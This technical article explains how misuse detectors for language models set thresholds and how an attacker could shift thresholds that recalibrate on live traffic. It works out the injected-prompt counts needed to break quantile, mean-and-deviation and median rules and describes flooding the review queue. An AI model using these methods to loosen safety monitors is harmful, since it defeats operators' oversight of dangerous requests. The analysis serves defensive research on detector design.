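# Manipulating misuse-detector thresholds that recalibrate on unlabeled traffic

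## How misuse detectors set thresholds, and why operators reset them from live traffic

A misuse detector is a program that identifies when people ask a language model for help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. It gives each prompt a score, which is higher for more suspicious prompts. The operator chooses a threshold, T, and the detector flags every prompt that scores above it. The system may then refuse the prompt, send it to a slower but better classifier, or queue it for a human reviewer.

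A threshold that works well on one month's prompts can work poorly on the next month's, so some schemes periodically recompute T from the scores of recent traffic. Nobody has labeled that traffic as benign or harmful, and anyone with an account can add to it. An attacker who sends enough of the right prompts may therefore be able to move T without modifying the detector. How far T moves, and how many prompts that takes, depend on the rule for recomputing it.

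### From a score to a decision

Many of these scores come from an activation probe. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state or activation, for every token (roughly, every word fragment). A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. For the simplest kind, the linear probe, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the score of a prompt with n tokens as

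$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token j at one layer of the model and w is a list of weights learned from labeled examples. The model computes the hidden states anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing extra. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

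Suppose an operator has 20 benign prompts that score 1, 2, 3, ..., 20 and five harmful ones that score 15.5, 18.5, 22, 25 and 30. The operator picks a target rate α, the share of prompts in a calibration set that the detector should flag, and sets the threshold T to the (1 − α) quantile of that set's scores. If α is 5% and the calibration set is the 20 benign prompts, T is 19, and only the prompt that scores 20 lies above it. The false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts flagged, is then 1 in 20, or 5%. The detection rate, the share of harmful prompts flagged, is 3 in 5, or 60%.

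Papers on detectors usually report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscores a randomly chosen benign one. Here there are 100 such pairs and the harmful prompt wins 93 of them, so the AUROC is 0.93. T appears nowhere in that calculation. Now let every score shift by the same amount while T stays at 19:

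| | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as calibrated | 5% | 60% | 0.93 |
| Every score 3 higher | 20% | 80% | 0.93 |
| Every score 3 lower | 0% | 40% | 0.93 |

A detector can also have a high AUROC and catch no harmful prompts. If all five harmful prompts scored 18.5, each would outscore 18 of the 20 benign ones, for an AUROC of 0.90, but a threshold of T = 19 would miss all five. Lowering T to 18 would flag all five and one more benign prompt.

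### Why a fixed threshold fails

The usual way to pick T is to score prompts that are surely benign and take the quantile. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how such a threshold performs on prompts from real users. They used four open chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) and four detectors that read a model's internals. One was a linear probe trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. MTK, which they studied most closely, compares a prompt with stored benign and malicious examples and tracks, layer by layer, how the two kinds rank by closeness to it. GradSafe compares gradients, the changes that training on a prompt would make to the model's weights, and HiddenDetect analyzes hidden states. For comparison, they included a fifth detector that measured only how improbable the text was.

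They set the threshold T for a nominal 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then counted false positives on 500 prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts. The linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of the benign ToxicChat prompts. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model, and GradSafe flagged 30.4% on Mistral. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%.

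Two hundred prompts is not many, and by the paper's own bound chance alone could carry the realized rate to about 9%. Most combinations exceeded that as well. Sample size was not the cause in any case: MTK thresholds set on equally few ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false positives than those set on Dolly. Dolly prompts scored lower than what users actually type, which put T too low. (For MTK and the linear probe, Dolly had also supplied some of the benign examples used to build the detector.)

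The natural repair is to set T on real users' prompts instead. For the linear probe this had a price, which the table gives as the average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreaks, prompts built to get around a model's refusals:

| Model | False-positive rate on ToxicChat, T from Dolly | Detection rate, T from Dolly | Detection rate, T from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
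| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The false-positive rate fell back to near or below 5%, and the detection rate dropped by 20 to 36 percentage points because much of the earlier detection had come from flagging far too much.

The recalibrated detectors also barely caught some families, which the averages hid. One family appends an optimized suffix to the request. MTK ranked it well on Llama-2, with an AUROC of 0.942, but detected only 11.4% of it; on Llama-3 the figures were 0.918 and 0.2%. The five prompts at 18.5 in the toy case show the same problem. On Llama-2, lowering T enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of the family from 11.4% to 100%. When a family's scores bunch near T, manipulating T slightly can therefore determine whether the detector catches all of it or almost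 none.

Such gaps appeared in 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, where at least one sizable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate under 20%. At a 1% target, no internal detector had an average detection rate above 41.6%. Some failures were unrelated to T. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.586 on the suffix family, little better than chance, so changing the threshold could not fix it.

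Tehabsim and colleagues could repair individual gaps by changing the detector. When they replaced 200 of MTK's malicious examples with ones that resembled the suffix attacks, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average over the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. But this method changes the detector's scores. From here on, recalibration means resetting the threshold T without changing the detector.

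The simulated attackers in these experiments sent published jailbreaks and did not adapt to the detector, so the numbers reflect an ordinary mismatch between calibration data and users, not manipulation. The same mismatch develops over time. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies how to detect customers who copy a model by querying it through many accounts. Its thresholds, set on early weeks, fired on 12% of later attack-free weeks, against a nominal 1%. Updating the underlying model can also cause a mismatch. Shire and Kim (2026) found this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, even though AUROC barely changed.

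Collecting more calibration data does not fix a mismatch between that data and live traffic. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) separates whether a calibration sample is large enough to certify a threshold from whether it resembles the traffic the detector will meet. The required size can be calculated. If the threshold T is the highest of m independent benign scores, the true false-positive rate exceeds α only if all m scores fell in the lower 1 − α of the distribution, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. That probability drops below 5% at m = 59 for α = 5%, and at m = 299 for α = 1%. Adding more old prompts cannot show that the sample resembles current traffic, which is the argument for calibrating on recent ones.

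### What developers have published

Google's account is the most explicit about the choice of T. Kramár and colleagues built probes to spot prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They chose T by minimizing a weighted error on validation data, which consisted of ordinary benign prompts and short attack prompts. With the weights they give, the quantity to minimize is

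$$\frac{50\,\mathrm{FPR} + 5\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{55}$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate and TPR the detection rate. One extra point of false positives thus weighs as much as ten points of missed attacks, on the reasoning that real attacks are very rare. The benign prompts included samples of user traffic with personal information removed. So live traffic did enter the calculation, but as a stored sample that the researchers had assembled and treated as benign.

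Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model guarded by one classifier on its inputs and another on its outputs. The developers tested pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that detected the most jailbreaks in a sample set while staying within caps on false positives. One cap limited the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat to 0.5 percentage points above that of an unguarded system. An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, had refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The developers then recalibrated the thresholds and changed the training data and the classifiers, and a version covering the same subjects had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. The paper does not isolate how much of that drop came from the thresholds.

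Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. On production traffic, two of the systems calibrated this way refused 0.073% and 0.038%, so a fixed T again missed its target, this time by refusing less than intended. In their final two-stage system, a probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month of shadow operation. For an earlier two-stage version, they set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming (attacks that testers wrote). In these accounts, people choose a threshold first and then check it against production traffic.

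There is no known public report of a deployed misuse detector that recalibrates automatically on unlabeled traffic, though one may exist. Sharma and colleagues state that they left out certain details to protect their system, and a schedule for resetting thresholds is the sort of detail a careful developer might omit.

Some proposals include automatic or rolling recalibration. In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) look for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger sets off, by recording how often a large model accepts the words that a small draft model proposes. Acceptance on clean prompts averaged about 0.68 for summarization and 0.83 for mathematics problems, so a threshold fitted to one workload works poorly on the other even where clean and triggered prompts remain well separated. They advise operators to calibrate on recent traffic and refresh the threshold as the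 workload changes. They assume that operators have some benign traffic for calibration, and call this realistic because most production traffic should be benign. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* recommends calibrating on whole historical weeks, each compared with a reference from an earlier period.

### The recalibration loop

In outline, such a scheme runs in a circle:

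```
new prompt --> score --> above T? --> flag or pass
                 |          ^
                 v          |
         store in window --> recompute T
```

The detector, whose weights never change, scores each prompt and compares the score with the current threshold, T. The system also stores the scores from a window of recent prompts, say the last 100,000. At intervals it recomputes T from the window, for example as the 99th percentile, and applies the new value to later prompts.

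Shipping provides a published example of a threshold that an attacker could raise during recalibration. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) is about checking whether a ship's radio matches the identity number it broadcasts. A threshold fixed when the ships enrolled raised far too many false alarms days later because the scores of genuine transmissions had drifted. The paper's solution is to take the earliest quarter of the transmissions from enrolled ships after deployment, find the smallest threshold at which at most 5% of the test sequences in that portion raise an alarm, and use that threshold from then on. This requires no examples of attacks, but the transmissions must be genuine, and they are selected by the identity each transmitter claims. The paper acknowledges that an impostor transmitting during that period would pass for an enrolled ship and raise the threshold.

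Any prompt that somebody sends can enter the window. The window will therefore hold benign prompts, some harmful prompts from people with no interest in T, and possibly prompts that an attacker sent to move T. Prevalence is the share of traffic that is harmful, and the injected share, ε, is the attacker's fraction of the window. Without labels, α fixes the share of all prompts that the detector flags, rather than the share of benign prompts it flags. With α at 1% and a prevalence of 0.4%, a detector that caught every harmful prompt would have only 0.6% of traffic left for false positives. A real surge in harmful prompts would therefore raise T even if nobody were trying to manipulate it. An operator can avoid this ambiguity by using a trusted reference set of benign prompts that outsiders can't write or alter, though the set may become outdated.

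### The attacker

An attacker's main resource is the share of traffic they can inject. One percent of a 100,000-prompt window is 1,000 prompts, which is easy to send with a script and many accounts but hard to type by hand. In statistics, the breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest injected share that can push it arbitrarily far. A single extreme value can do this to a plain average of unbounded scores. Attackers may do damage well below the breakdown point, since they only need to move T past the scores of the prompts they care about.

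Attackers' knowledge of the detector varies more. An outsider may know only that a detector exists, or may see which prompts are refused and so learn roughly where the threshold T lies. Someone with a copy of the model and the probe can compute scores exactly and use them to choose which prompts to inject. Shire and Kim assume an attacker who knows the probe, its layer and its threshold, but they state that they do not show anyone has such access. Their results under that assumption indicate what an attacker could do under a given threshold rule in a bad case, and do not estimate what a typical abuser could do.

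Most attackers would want to raise the threshold T so that the detector flags fewer prompts and their harmful ones pass. Some might want to lower T so that the detector flags many ordinary users. That could overwhelm the reviewers or discredit the detector enough that the operator switches it off.

An attacker who wants to loosen T under a quantile rule will typically inject high-scoring prompts, which the detector flags, so the consequences of a flag matter. If flags lead to suspended accounts, each injected prompt puts an account at risk. In a two-stage system, a flag may have almost no consequence for the attacker. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that exchanges flagged by the first stage go to the stronger classifier and are not refused at that point. An injected prompt that scores high on the probe but that the stronger classifier then clears would look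 like any other false alarm. If such a system also reset its first threshold from traffic (Anthropic is not known to do this), loosening that threshold would keep harmful exchanges from reaching the second stage.

Manipulating the threshold differs from evasion, the security term for disguising a single prompt. In the toy example, a harmful prompt scored 22 and T was 19. To evade the detector, an attacker must reword the prompt until it scores 19 or less and still gets a useful answer from the model. An attacker who manipulates the threshold can leave the prompt unchanged and inject other prompts to raise T to 22. Only the injected prompts' scores matter, so they need not be harmful or get useful answers. The new T applies to everyone, so other people's harmful prompts scoring 22 or less also pass until the next recalibration. An attacker can also combine the two methods, for example by rewording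 the prompt to score 20.5 and raising T by 1.5 points.

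## Thresholds set at a quantile of recent scores

The simplest way to reset T from traffic is to repeat the calculation that originally set it. The operator sorts the scores in the window and sets T at the (1 − α) quantile, so that a share α of the scores lies above it. With α at 1% and a window of 100,000 prompts, T is the score that 1,000 prompts exceed. The rule requires no labels and no assumption about how the scores are distributed. If a model update adds 3 points to every score, the next reset adds 3 points to T, and the detector again flags the prompts it flagged before the update.

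Anyone who can get prompts into the window can also take up some of those 1,000 places. In the toy example, 20 benign prompts scored 1 to 20, and a target rate of 5% put T at 19. Suppose an attacker adds one prompt that scores 25. Five percent of 21 is 1.05, so still only one prompt can score above T. That is now the attacker's prompt, so T rises to 20. If the attacker adds a second prompt that scores 25, the two are tied and can't both be above T, so T rises to 25. At the original threshold, the detector flagged three of the five harmful prompts, those that scored 22, 25 and 30. Now it flags only the one that scored 30.

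### How many prompts it takes

Suppose injected prompts make up a share ε of the window and all of them score above the new T. The prompts above T are a share α of the window. The attacker's account for ε of that, which leaves α − ε for everyone else's. Since everyone else's prompts make up 1 − ε of the window, the share of them that the detector flags is

$$\frac{\alpha-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

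With no injection, the detector flags a fraction α of other users' prompts. This fraction falls to zero at ε = α, when all the scores above T come from the attacker's prompts. Past that point, T lies among the injected scores, and the attacker can push it as high as those scores go.

The breakdown point of the rule is therefore α. The usual definition, which *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) takes from the statisticians Donoho and Huber, counts the added values as a share of the enlarged sample, just as ε does. (If scores have a ceiling, as probabilities do, breakdown means pushing T to the ceiling.)

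Quantiles' reputation for robustness comes from the median. Its breakdown point is 50%, which is the best possible for any estimator that shifts and scales with the data, according to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017). *When large n is not enough* (2015) gives the breakdown point of the p-th quantile as the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the 99th percentile has a breakdown point of 1%.

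An operator who lowers α to refuse fewer ordinary users also lowers the number of prompts an attacker needs. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds for a 0.1% refusal rate. Their system is not known to reset T from recent traffic, but if a system with the same target did so from a window of 100,000 prompts, about 100 injected prompts would be enough to break it.

### A worked case

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Harmful prompts are too rare to affect the threshold T, the target rate α is 1%, and the window holds 100,000 prompts. All the injected prompts score above the resulting T.

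| Injected prompts | Injected share (ε) | T | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.33 | 1.00% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 2.57 | 0.50% | 66.5% |
| 900 | 0.9% | 3.09 | 0.10% | 46.5% |
| 990 | 0.99% | 3.72 | 0.01% | 23.7% |

The last prompts reduce detection the most. The first 500 lower it by 8.5 points, the next 400 by 20, and the 90 after those by almost 23. Each place the attacker takes raises T to the next higher benign score, and the highest scores are far apart.

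In every row of the table, an injected prompt that scores 4 has the same effect on T as one that scores 40, because both are above T. But once the attacker has more than 1,000 prompts in the window, their scores determine T. If 1,001 injected prompts all score 5, T is 5 and the detection rate is 2.3%.

Real scores are more clustered than a normal distribution, which can help the attacker. In the optimized-suffix case from Tehabsim and colleagues, the detector caught every attack in the family at one threshold but only 11.4% of them at a slightly higher one, where the false-positive rate was 5.4%. If a quantile rule with α at 7.6% had set the lower threshold, an attacker would have had to supply 2.3% of the window to raise T to the higher one.

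Not every injected prompt has to land above T. If a share g of them does, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\alpha-g\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

When g equals α, this expression equals α, so injected prompts that score like everyone else's do not move T. A larger g loosens T, and a smaller g tightens it. The same expression follows from a bound proved in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) for a closely related method, conformal outlier detection. That method flags an item if at most a share α of reference scores are at least as high as its own, with a small correction for sample size.

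Bashari and colleagues also measured the effect of outliers getting into the reference by accident. They used ordinary photographs as the normal items, drew the outliers from six other image collections, and aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. With 1% of the reference contaminated, the actual false-positive rate was 0.8%, and the same detector with a clean reference found 1.17 times as many outliers. With 5% contaminated, the rate was 0.4% and the clean reference found 1.96 times as many, so the contaminated detector missed about half the outliers it would otherwise have caught. At a target of 3% the loss was smaller, as the formula implies, and the clean reference found 1.45 times as many.

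By the formula, a false-positive rate of 0.8% at 1% contamination means that only about a fifth of the stray outliers scored above T. An attacker who chooses prompts by their scores can put all of them above T, and then the same 1% is enough to break the rule. Such accidental contamination is tolerable for many uses of outlier detection because it never pushes false alarms above the target, but for a misuse detector the main worry is missed detections.

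### Which way the threshold moves

A flood of low-scoring prompts tightens T. None of them takes a place above it, so other people's prompts fill every place, and the flagged share of other traffic becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\varepsilon}$$

This attack takes many injected prompts. In the worked case, an attacker who fills half the window with 50,000 prompts lowers T from 2.33 to 2.05, which doubles the false-positive rate to 2% and raises the detection rate to about 83%. Halving the false-positive rate takes only about 500 prompts. To lower T as far as possible, the attacker would have to supply 99% of the window.

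A new customer whose software sends huge numbers of routine requests would also tighten T for everyone else, without meaning to.

An attacker who lowers T makes the detector better at catching harmful prompts, so the attack helps them only if the false alarms overwhelm the operator. In *SherAgent* (2026), a study of security operations centers, analysts took 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert, and hundreds of high-priority alerts arrived each day. At that pace, 1,000 extra false alarms would take between 170 and 330 hours. Reading a flagged prompt is probably quicker than tracing an intrusion, but a team that suddenly has twice as many to read may well raise T by hand, and the attacker would then have loosened the detector indirectly. This is a guess about how overloaded teams behave, and there is no known public account of it happening to a misuse detector.

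Injected prompts that score only slightly above T raise it, but no higher than their own scores. If every injected prompt in the worked case scores 2.6, T reaches 2.6 once they fill 0.54% of the window and stays there however many more the attacker sends. The detection rate is then 65.5%. An attacker who wants a particular harmful prompt to pass must find prompts to inject that score at least as high as the harmful one.

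### What the operator can see

A prompt loosens T only if it scores above the current quantile of the window. If T is up to date, the detector will flag every such prompt on arrival. But if T has become too high, for example because a model update lowered everyone's scores, prompts could score below the old T and still make the next T higher than it would otherwise be.

The flags leave a trail, though the total number of them can mislead. Take the worked case again, and let the attacker supply 0.9% of traffic for one window, carry on for a while after the reset, and then stop:

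| Period | Share of all traffic flagged | Attacker's share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1.0% | none |
| Injection, old T still in force | 1.9% | 48% |
| Injection, after the reset | 1.0% | 90% |
| Injection over, T not yet reset again | 0.1% | none |

After the reset, the overall flag rate returns to its target because the rule sets the threshold to produce that rate. An operator who watched only the flag rate would see it rise briefly and return to normal, even though the detection rate had dropped from 75% to 46.5%. Nine in ten flags now come from the attacker. Someone who reads the flags or groups them by account has a good chance of noticing this, which is one reason to cap each account's contribution to the window. In a two-stage system, there may be no such reader because a second classifier handles most flags.

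Small windows also make an attack harder to detect. Shire and Kim calculated that when 1,000 benign prompts set T for a 1% target, sampling alone gives the realized false-positive rate a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. That variation would hide the effect of three injected prompts. With a window of 100,000, the standard deviation is about 0.03 points, and any trusted measurement of the rate would reveal an attack that moved it by half a point.

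### Fixed review budgets

Some operators use this rule without ever computing a quantile. If reviewers can read K prompts a day and choose the K with the highest scores out of N, they have set T at the (1 − K/N) quantile of that day's traffic. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that review capacity normally determines α. They also note that when misuse is rare, a budget for all flagged traffic is nearly the same as a budget for false positives, since almost every flag is a false alarm. In their tests of monitors for AI agents, they set the threshold using only benign transcripts, so that the share of harmful ones could not affect it.

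Under a daily budget of K reviewed prompts, an attacker who sends m prompts with very high scores leaves K − m places for everyone else, and K such prompts leave none. Flooding the detector with low-scoring prompts doesn't help the attacker, because the budget doesn't grow with traffic and reviewers still read the K highest-scoring prompts.

*Facade* (2024) describes a detector for employees who misuse their access to company data. Each day, analysts audit the K highest-ranked people, skipping anyone they audited in the previous seven days, so a person who ranks high all week takes up one place instead of seven. Without that exclusion, the same people tended to top the list day after day, and the analysts found fewer attackers at every budget size.

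A queue can also fill up without an attacker trying to fill it. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed an intrusion detector's scores on recorded computer activity, with a limit of ten alerts at a time. Alerts from earlier periods had already filled the queue, so both alerts that pointed to the real attack were lost, even though four of the detector's five component models agreed on them. Raising the limit recovered them. The queue kept alerts by arrival time, so a flood of alerts would only have needed to arrive early and score above T. The two lost alerts belonged to a single episode, and on another recording the ten-alert limit kept both attack campaigns while a limit of five lost both. These cases show that such losses are possible but are little evidence of how common they are.

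Choosing at random which flags to review would make the queue harder to block. An attacker who flooded the queue would lower each prompt's chance of review, but not to zero. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) analyzes a defender who randomizes in this way against an attacker who knows the policy and the defender's past choices but cannot know the next one.

### Resetting a threshold after a model update

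Shire and Kim made the most direct measurements of how this rule behaves on misuse detectors. They trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set T to flag 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. Then they replaced the language model with a later public version, leaving the probe and T unchanged. They tested 16 such updates, two of them on two data sets, for 18 cases in all.

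In ten of the 18 cases the false-positive rate at least doubled. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. The detection rate also rose in that case, from 39.6% to 79.1%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In one case, between two releases of the instruction-trained Mistral, the detection rate instead fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with little change in AUROC. Eight of the ten large false-positive increases were in the first nine cases, most of which compared a base model with its instruction-trained version. Those nine also differed from the rest in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the kind of update may not be the cause.

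The probe still ranked prompts about as well as before, so the obvious fix was to move T. Shire and Kim tried two ways of doing this on the first nine cases.

The first way was to score 1,000 stored benign prompts with the updated model and set T so that 1% of them reached it. Averaged over repeated random splits of the data, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in every case. This requires running the 1,000 prompts through the model once, with no new labels. It does not necessarily restore the old detection rate. In the case with the largest jump, the probe detected 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, against 39.6% before the update.

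The second way, quantile transfer, uses live traffic. Before the update, the researchers found T's rank among the scores of 1,000 unlabeled traffic prompts, ten of them harmful. After the update, they set T at the same rank among the new scores. The resulting false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times the target, as long as the share of harmful prompts stayed the same. Without an attacker, live traffic worked nearly as well as the stored benign prompts.

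#### Poisoning the reference

Next, they replaced part of each 1,000-prompt reference with harmful prompts, choosing the ones the probe scored highest after the update. The simulated attacker could write to the stored set in one version of the test and contribute to live traffic in the other.

Against the stored set, five poisoned prompts were enough to cost 10 points of detection in four of the nine cases, and ten did so in the other five. With ten, the detector collapsed everywhere and flagged between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. The count agrees with the formula above. Solved for a number of prompts, it says that lifting T to some score s takes about

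$$m = \frac{n\,(\alpha - q)}{1-\alpha}$$

injected prompts, where n is the number of benign prompts in the reference and q is the share of them that already score above s. To lift T above every benign prompt, q is zero, and with n = 1,000 and α = 1% the answer is 10.1. T then lies among the injected scores, which here were the most extreme that the researchers could find, and very few other harmful prompts score that high.

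Defeating quantile transfer took slightly more poisoned prompts. Ten in 1,000 lowered detection by at least 10 percentage points in all nine cases, but the detector still flagged between 15.3% and 48.9% of harmful prompts. Twenty reduced that to between 0.9% and 1.8%. The original T flagged 1% of the benign prompts and between 37% and 71% of the ten harmful ones, so roughly 14 to 17 of the 1,000 prompts scored above it. Quantile transfer keeps the same number above the new threshold, so its effective α is about 1.4% to 1.7%. Twenty injected prompts are enough to fill all 14 to 17 places above the threshold, whereas ten leave a few for other prompts.

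The researchers repeated the poisoning with benign prompts that scored high. Against each of the repairs, the attacker needed at least as large a share of benign prompts as of harmful ones to cause a 10-point loss. The researchers also tried harmful prompts chosen to avoid triggering a check on the reference's mean and spread. In the main analysis, the same number of prompts had less effect under this restriction wherever a comparison was possible. A comparison was often impossible because the check was already triggered before any poisoning in 22 of 36 combinations.

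The worst figures, 0.6% to 1.7%, apply to a stored reference, which an attacker who can only send prompts cannot reach if the operator protects it. The quantile-transfer figures are the relevant ones for recalibration on traffic. All of these figures come from references of exactly 1,000 prompts, open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and two public collections of labeled prompts (Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix). The experiments assume the attacker has access, and the simulated attacker selected existing prompts rather than writing new ones. Because the formula depends on shares, there is good reason to expect the same collapse at about 1,000 prompts in 100,000, but nobody appears to have tested it at that size. Finding 1,000 prompts that score above nearly all other traffic would also take more work than finding ten.

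#### A rise in ordinary misuse

Quantile transfer can fail without an attacker. Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts in traffic from 1% before the update to 5% after it. The detection rate fell to between 20.5% and 22.9% in the seven Aegis cases, and to 31.2% and 32.0% in the two WildGuardMix cases. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts, which a change in prevalence does not affect, gave detection rates of 35.1% to 72.1% across the nine cases. Under quantile transfer, the false-positive rate dropped to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, so ordinary users would have had fewer complaints than before.

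If any rule of this kind flags a share α of all traffic and a share π of the traffic is harmful, its detection rate cannot exceed α/π, even if every flag is correct. Here, the rule could flag only 14 to 17 prompts and 50 were harmful, so the maximum detection rate was 27% to 34%. The measured rates were just below that. At a prevalence of 25%, the maximum was between 5% and 7%, and the measured rates were 3.7% to 6.6%.

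This makes the rule weakest when the detector is most needed, such as in the days after a new jailbreak spreads. It also means the operator cannot tell from T alone whether an attacker has manipulated it.

#### Rescaling the probe's inputs

Shire and Kim also tested restandardization, a repair that does not change T. Before the probe weights the numbers in a hidden state, it subtracts an average from each one and divides the result by a standard deviation, both computed from its training prompts. Restandardization recomputes these averages and standard deviations from new prompts. Because this changes the scores, it is closely related to recalibration but not strictly a form of it.

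Recomputing the probe's averages from a reference set with equal parts harmful and benign prompts, like the training set, brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times the target. Recomputing them from live traffic in which 1% of prompts were harmful raised the rate to between 4.7 and 9.8 times the target in the Aegis cases, and to 22 and 24 times in the WildGuardMix cases. In eight of the nine cases, using live traffic was worse than doing nothing. The original averages lay midway between harmful and benign prompts. Traffic is almost entirely benign, so its averages lie close to the benign prompts, and every prompt looks more harmful when measured from them.

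Poisoning had much less effect on this repair. Lowering detection by 10 points required poisoning 10% of the reference in the Aegis cases and 25% in the WildGuardMix cases, because ten extreme prompts in a thousand barely change the average but can fill every place above the 99th percentile. This resistance is of little use because, even without poisoning, the repair flags at least four times as many benign prompts as it should.

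## Thresholds set from averages, spreads or fitted curves

A quantile rule with a 1% target depends on the top hundredth of the window, and an attacker can break it by supplying about that many prompts. Other rules estimate T from the shape of the whole score distribution. The simplest one takes the mean of the scores in the window and adds k standard deviations:

$$T = \text{mean} + k \times \text{standard deviation}$$

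If the scores follow a normal distribution, k = 2.33 leaves 1% of them above T.

A threshold calculated from the mean and standard deviation uses every score in the window, so it varies less by chance than a quantile does. With 1,000 normally distributed benign scores, the sample's 99th percentile has a standard error of about 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for the formula. The formula can also set a threshold for a 0.1% target from 500 scores, which are too few to estimate that quantile directly.

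The formula also loses less detection than a percentile threshold when ordinary misuse rises. In the previous section's worked case, benign scores are around 0, harmful scores are around 3 and the detection rate is 75%. If 5% of traffic becomes harmful, the 99th percentile rises to 3.85 and the detection rate falls to 20%. With the formula, T is 2.93 and the detection rate is 53%.

### How harmless prompts can raise the threshold

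A standard deviation measures distance from the mean in both directions. A prompt that scores far below the rest widens it just as one far above does, and the formula adds k times that width to the mean. Suppose prompts that all score v make up a share ε of the window, and the rest are benign. Then

$$T = \varepsilon v + k\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)(1+\varepsilon v^2)}$$

If an attacker fills 5% of the window with prompts that score −5, the mean falls by 0.25, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.46, so the threshold T rises from 2.33 to about 3.15. The false-positive rate drops from 1% to about 0.08%, and the detection rate drops from 75% to 44%. In a window of 100,000 prompts, this attack takes 5,000, whereas about 900 high-scoring prompts would do similar damage to a quantile rule. However, the detector flags none of the 5,000 because their scores are far below the threshold.

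According to the formula, a small flood of injected prompts tightens T if they score between about −1.5 and 0.7, and loosens it if they score outside that range. A new customer who sends huge numbers of very routine requests could therefore loosen this rule by accident, but would tighten a quantile rule.

An attacker may not be able to find prompts that score −5. In a normal distribution, almost no ordinary prompt scores that low, and about one in 740 scores below −3. A 5% flood at −3 raises T to only 2.58, and a 20% flood raises it to 2.88, which still leaves a detection rate of 55%. The attack also depends on the scale of the scores. If the detector reports a probability and most benign prompts already score close to 0, the attacker's prompts can't score much lower, and a flood of zeros narrows the spread and lowers T. If the same detector reports log-odds, its scores may have a long lower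 tail.

In theory, this rule has a breakdown point of zero, like a plain average. But in a window of 100,000 prompts, a single prompt would have to lie about 290 standard deviations from the mean to raise T to 3.15.

Unlike an attack on a quantile rule, this attack gets none of the attacker's prompts flagged, but it lowers the overall flag rate from 1% to under 0.1%. An operator who tracks that rate would notice the drop, although a model update that lowered everyone's scores could also cause one that lasts until the next reset.

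### Median-based thresholds

The standard way to protect such a rule is to replace both of its ingredients. The median takes the place of the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) takes the place of the standard deviation. To compute the MAD, take each score's distance from the median, then find the median of those distances. For normally distributed scores, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so the rule becomes

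$$T = \text{median} + 1.4826\,k \times \text{MAD}$$

The table gives the T that each rule produces when an attacker supplies 5% of the window and all the injected prompts have the same score.

| Injected score | Mean and standard deviation | 99th percentile | Median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| −5 | 3.15 | 2.31 | 2.41 |
| −3 | 2.58 | 2.31 | 2.41 |
| 0 | 2.27 | 2.31 | 2.19 |
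| 5 | 3.65 | 5.00 | 2.54 |

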